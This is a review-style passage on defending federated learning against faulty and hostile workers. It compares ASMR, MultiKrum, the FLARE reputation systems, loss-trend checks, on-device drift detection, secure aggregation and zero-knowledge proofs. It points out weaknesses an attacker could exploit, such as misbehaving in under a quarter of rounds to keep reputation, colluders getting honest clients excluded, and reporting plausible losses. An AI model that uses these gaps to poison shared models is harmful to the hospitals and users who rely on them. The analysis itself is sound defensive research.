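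| Bad workers | ASMR: bad updates excluded | ASMR: accuracy | MultiKrum: bad updates excluded | MultiKrum: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, added noise | 100 | 92.5 | 84.2 | 90.2 |
| Hostile, reversed sign | 100 | 93.1 | 87.7 | 13.8 |
| Unreliable, spoiled images | 100 | 93.4 | 83.3 | 62.1 |
| Mixture of all three | 98.0 | 90.1 | 86.8 | 79.8 |

All four workers were bad in about a third of the rounds, so MultiKrum had to accept at least one of them in those rounds. When exactly three were bad in every round, MultiKrum excluded all three and was 2.8 points more accurate than ASMR on the mixture.

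ASMR excludes both broken and hostile workers but does not tell them apart. It gives each worker a single score, and a dirty lens and an attack can produce the same score. But it decides again each round which workers to exclude, so a clinic that cleans its scanner rejoins without anyone having to diagnose the problem.

The images were divided at random, so the experiments contained no honest worker with unusual data. Konstantin and colleagues also assume that bad updates are independent, and the method can fail when they are not. Suppose six honest workers have varied data and their models are 0.4 apart, while four colluders send identical models that are 0.9 away from the honest ones. The average distance to the other models is then 0.60 for the colluders and 0.62 for the honest workers, so ASMR would exclude the honest ones. Four scanners with the same defect could cause this by accident,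 so similar updates are poor evidence of collusion.

An unusual worker should differ from a malfunctioning one in how well its model fits its own data. *Beyond Parameter Space* describes malfunctioning workers as misaligned with all data distributions, whereas an honest worker with unusual data has a model that fits those data. The server can't check this without access to the data, and a model trained on mislabelled data may fit the wrong labels well.

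### Keeping a record of each worker

Reputation systems use a worker's history to respond more gradually. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) combines three scores into a reputation for each client. The first measures whether a client's update points the same way as its earlier ones, the second how far it lies from the other clients' updates, and the third how regularly the client takes part and responds. The server reduces a client's weight if its reputation falls below a threshold, and excludes the client only if its reputation falls below half that threshold.

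In tests with 30% of clients hostile, this leniency raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.7% without the reduced weights to 85.1% with the full system. Noisy but honest clients lost reputation for a while and then recovered.

Under the recovery rule, a good round adds 0.05 to a client's reputation and a suspicious one subtracts 0.15, so a camera that fogs up for two rounds needs six good ones to recover. By this rule alone, an attacker that misbehaves in less than a quarter of rounds loses no reputation in the long run. The adaptive attackers in the tests misbehaved in 30% of rounds, just above that limit, and would lose only 0.01 per round on average.

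None of the three scores measures intent. A sensor with a constant offset is consistent with its own past, and so is a steady attacker, while a phone with a bad connection loses reputation for responding irregularly. The system also did badly against attackers who imitated honest updates. Its F1 score on CIFAR-10 was 0.79 when attackers flipped labels and 0.29 under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. Younesi and colleagues present these as detection scores, but their table also gives a score for training without attackers, when there is nobody to detect. The figures may therefore describe the quality of the shared model instead, in which case the attack still succeeded.

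*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) uses a simpler record, the training loss that each client reports. The server reduces the weight of a client whose reported loss jumps suddenly for several rounds. In the experiment, the malicious client was detectable because it manipulated its reported loss. This method would not detect an attacker who reports plausible numbers, which is why Gill and colleagues object to methods that depend on clients' own reports.

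### Evidence from the device

A check on the device itself can use data that the server never sees. Chow, Raza and colleagues (2023) describe one in a different system also called *FLARE*. Small sensors run a copy of the model and record its confidence in each prediction. To detect drift without correct labels, the sensor compares these values with the model's confidences on test data, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 40% of the test confidences were below 0.9 and now 70% are, the statistic is at least 0.3. A rise of 0.2 in the statistic since the last check counts as drift, and the sensor then sends new data for retraining.

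In a test with 32 sensors, Chow and colleagues corrupted one sensor's images three times, for example by blurring them. The system responded after 13 seconds on average. With data sent at fixed intervals instead, the response took 215 or 1,684 seconds, depending on the interval.

All these changes were abrupt. A slow drift that raises the statistic by 0.05 between checks would never trigger the alarm, and neither would a fault that leaves the model confident but wrong. Chow and colleagues also assume that drift is harmless and add the new data to the training set. This works when the season changes, but it would train the model on a broken sensor's errors, and an attacker could use it to add poisoned images. The method detects only that something has changed, so a person still has to find out what.

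*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (2026) argues that physical measurements alone do not accurately separate faults from cyberattacks in power systems, and combines them with computer logs. It applies this method to five cases from systems such as solar installations, including injected false data, ordinary faults and corrupted memory. A similar investigation of a federated worker could check whether its errors began with a software update, a change of sensor or an unknown login.

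An attacker who controls a worker can fake log entries or a failed sensor test as easily as a gradient. It is harder to fake evidence from outside the worker, such as a technician's test of the sensor with a calibrated instrument, or records of the same fault in other devices from the same production batch. Hospitals can provide such evidence, but collecting it for millions of phones is hardly practical.

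### When the server sees only the sum

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that most of these methods need. In its usual form, each pair of workers agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three workers have the updates 1.0, 1.1 and 0.6. The first and second share the number 40, the first and third share 7, and the second and third share 12. They send

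$$1.0+40+7=48, \qquad 1.1-40+12=-26.9, \qquad 0.6-7-12=-18.4$$

The random numbers cancel in the sum, which is 2.7, so the server can compute the correct average of 0.9. The server cannot tell from the three messages alone which worker sent 0.6. Real protocols use modular arithmetic and have extra steps for workers that drop out.

Checks on the device still work with such messages, but FedDebug and ASMR don't, because both compare individual models. A reputation system can use only its records of participation and response times. The server can test whether the combined model has become worse, but it can't identify the worker responsible. It could request separate sums from smaller groups, as in the radio systems with time slots, but smaller groups give less privacy.

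### What a proof of correct computation covers

Cryptography can restore some of this evidence without revealing the updates. *VFEFL* (2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof as a way for one party to convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. A worker could prove, for example, that its hidden update came from running the agreed training program on its hidden data.

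Boudou and colleagues recommend such proofs based on their results on generalization. A worker would commit to its dataset before training, then prove that the data lie in the valid range and that each update follows from them. It could then not send out-of-range values or change its data in reaction to other workers, the two abilities that made arbitrary updates worse than bad data. But the proofs do not rule out corrupted data, so Boudou and colleagues would combine them with a robust rule. Committing to a fixed dataset also suits a hospital archive better than a phone that collects new text every day.

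*OPFL* (2026) has the same limit. Its clients commit to their inputs and gradients before a random draw determines the audit, so they cannot adjust the evidence afterwards. The paper states that this does not prevent poisoning by a client that runs the correct program on poisoned data.

A worker whose thermometer reads two degrees high also produces a valid proof, because it computes correctly on the wrong temperatures. A defective chip makes an honest worker's proof fail. The proof therefore separates bad data from bad computation, but either can be accidental or deliberate. A failed proof is a good reason to ignore an update and test the machine, but not to treat its owner as an attacker.

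Proofs can also work against honest workers with rare data. *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025) describes a system in which a client proves how similar its model is to a benchmark model, and the server uses this score to select clients. The proof guarantees that the client calculated the score correctly. The paper raises the concern that such a filter may keep the model from learning what is unique to outlying datasets. A clinic with unusual patients could fail the filter even with accurate scanners, correct labels and a valid proof.
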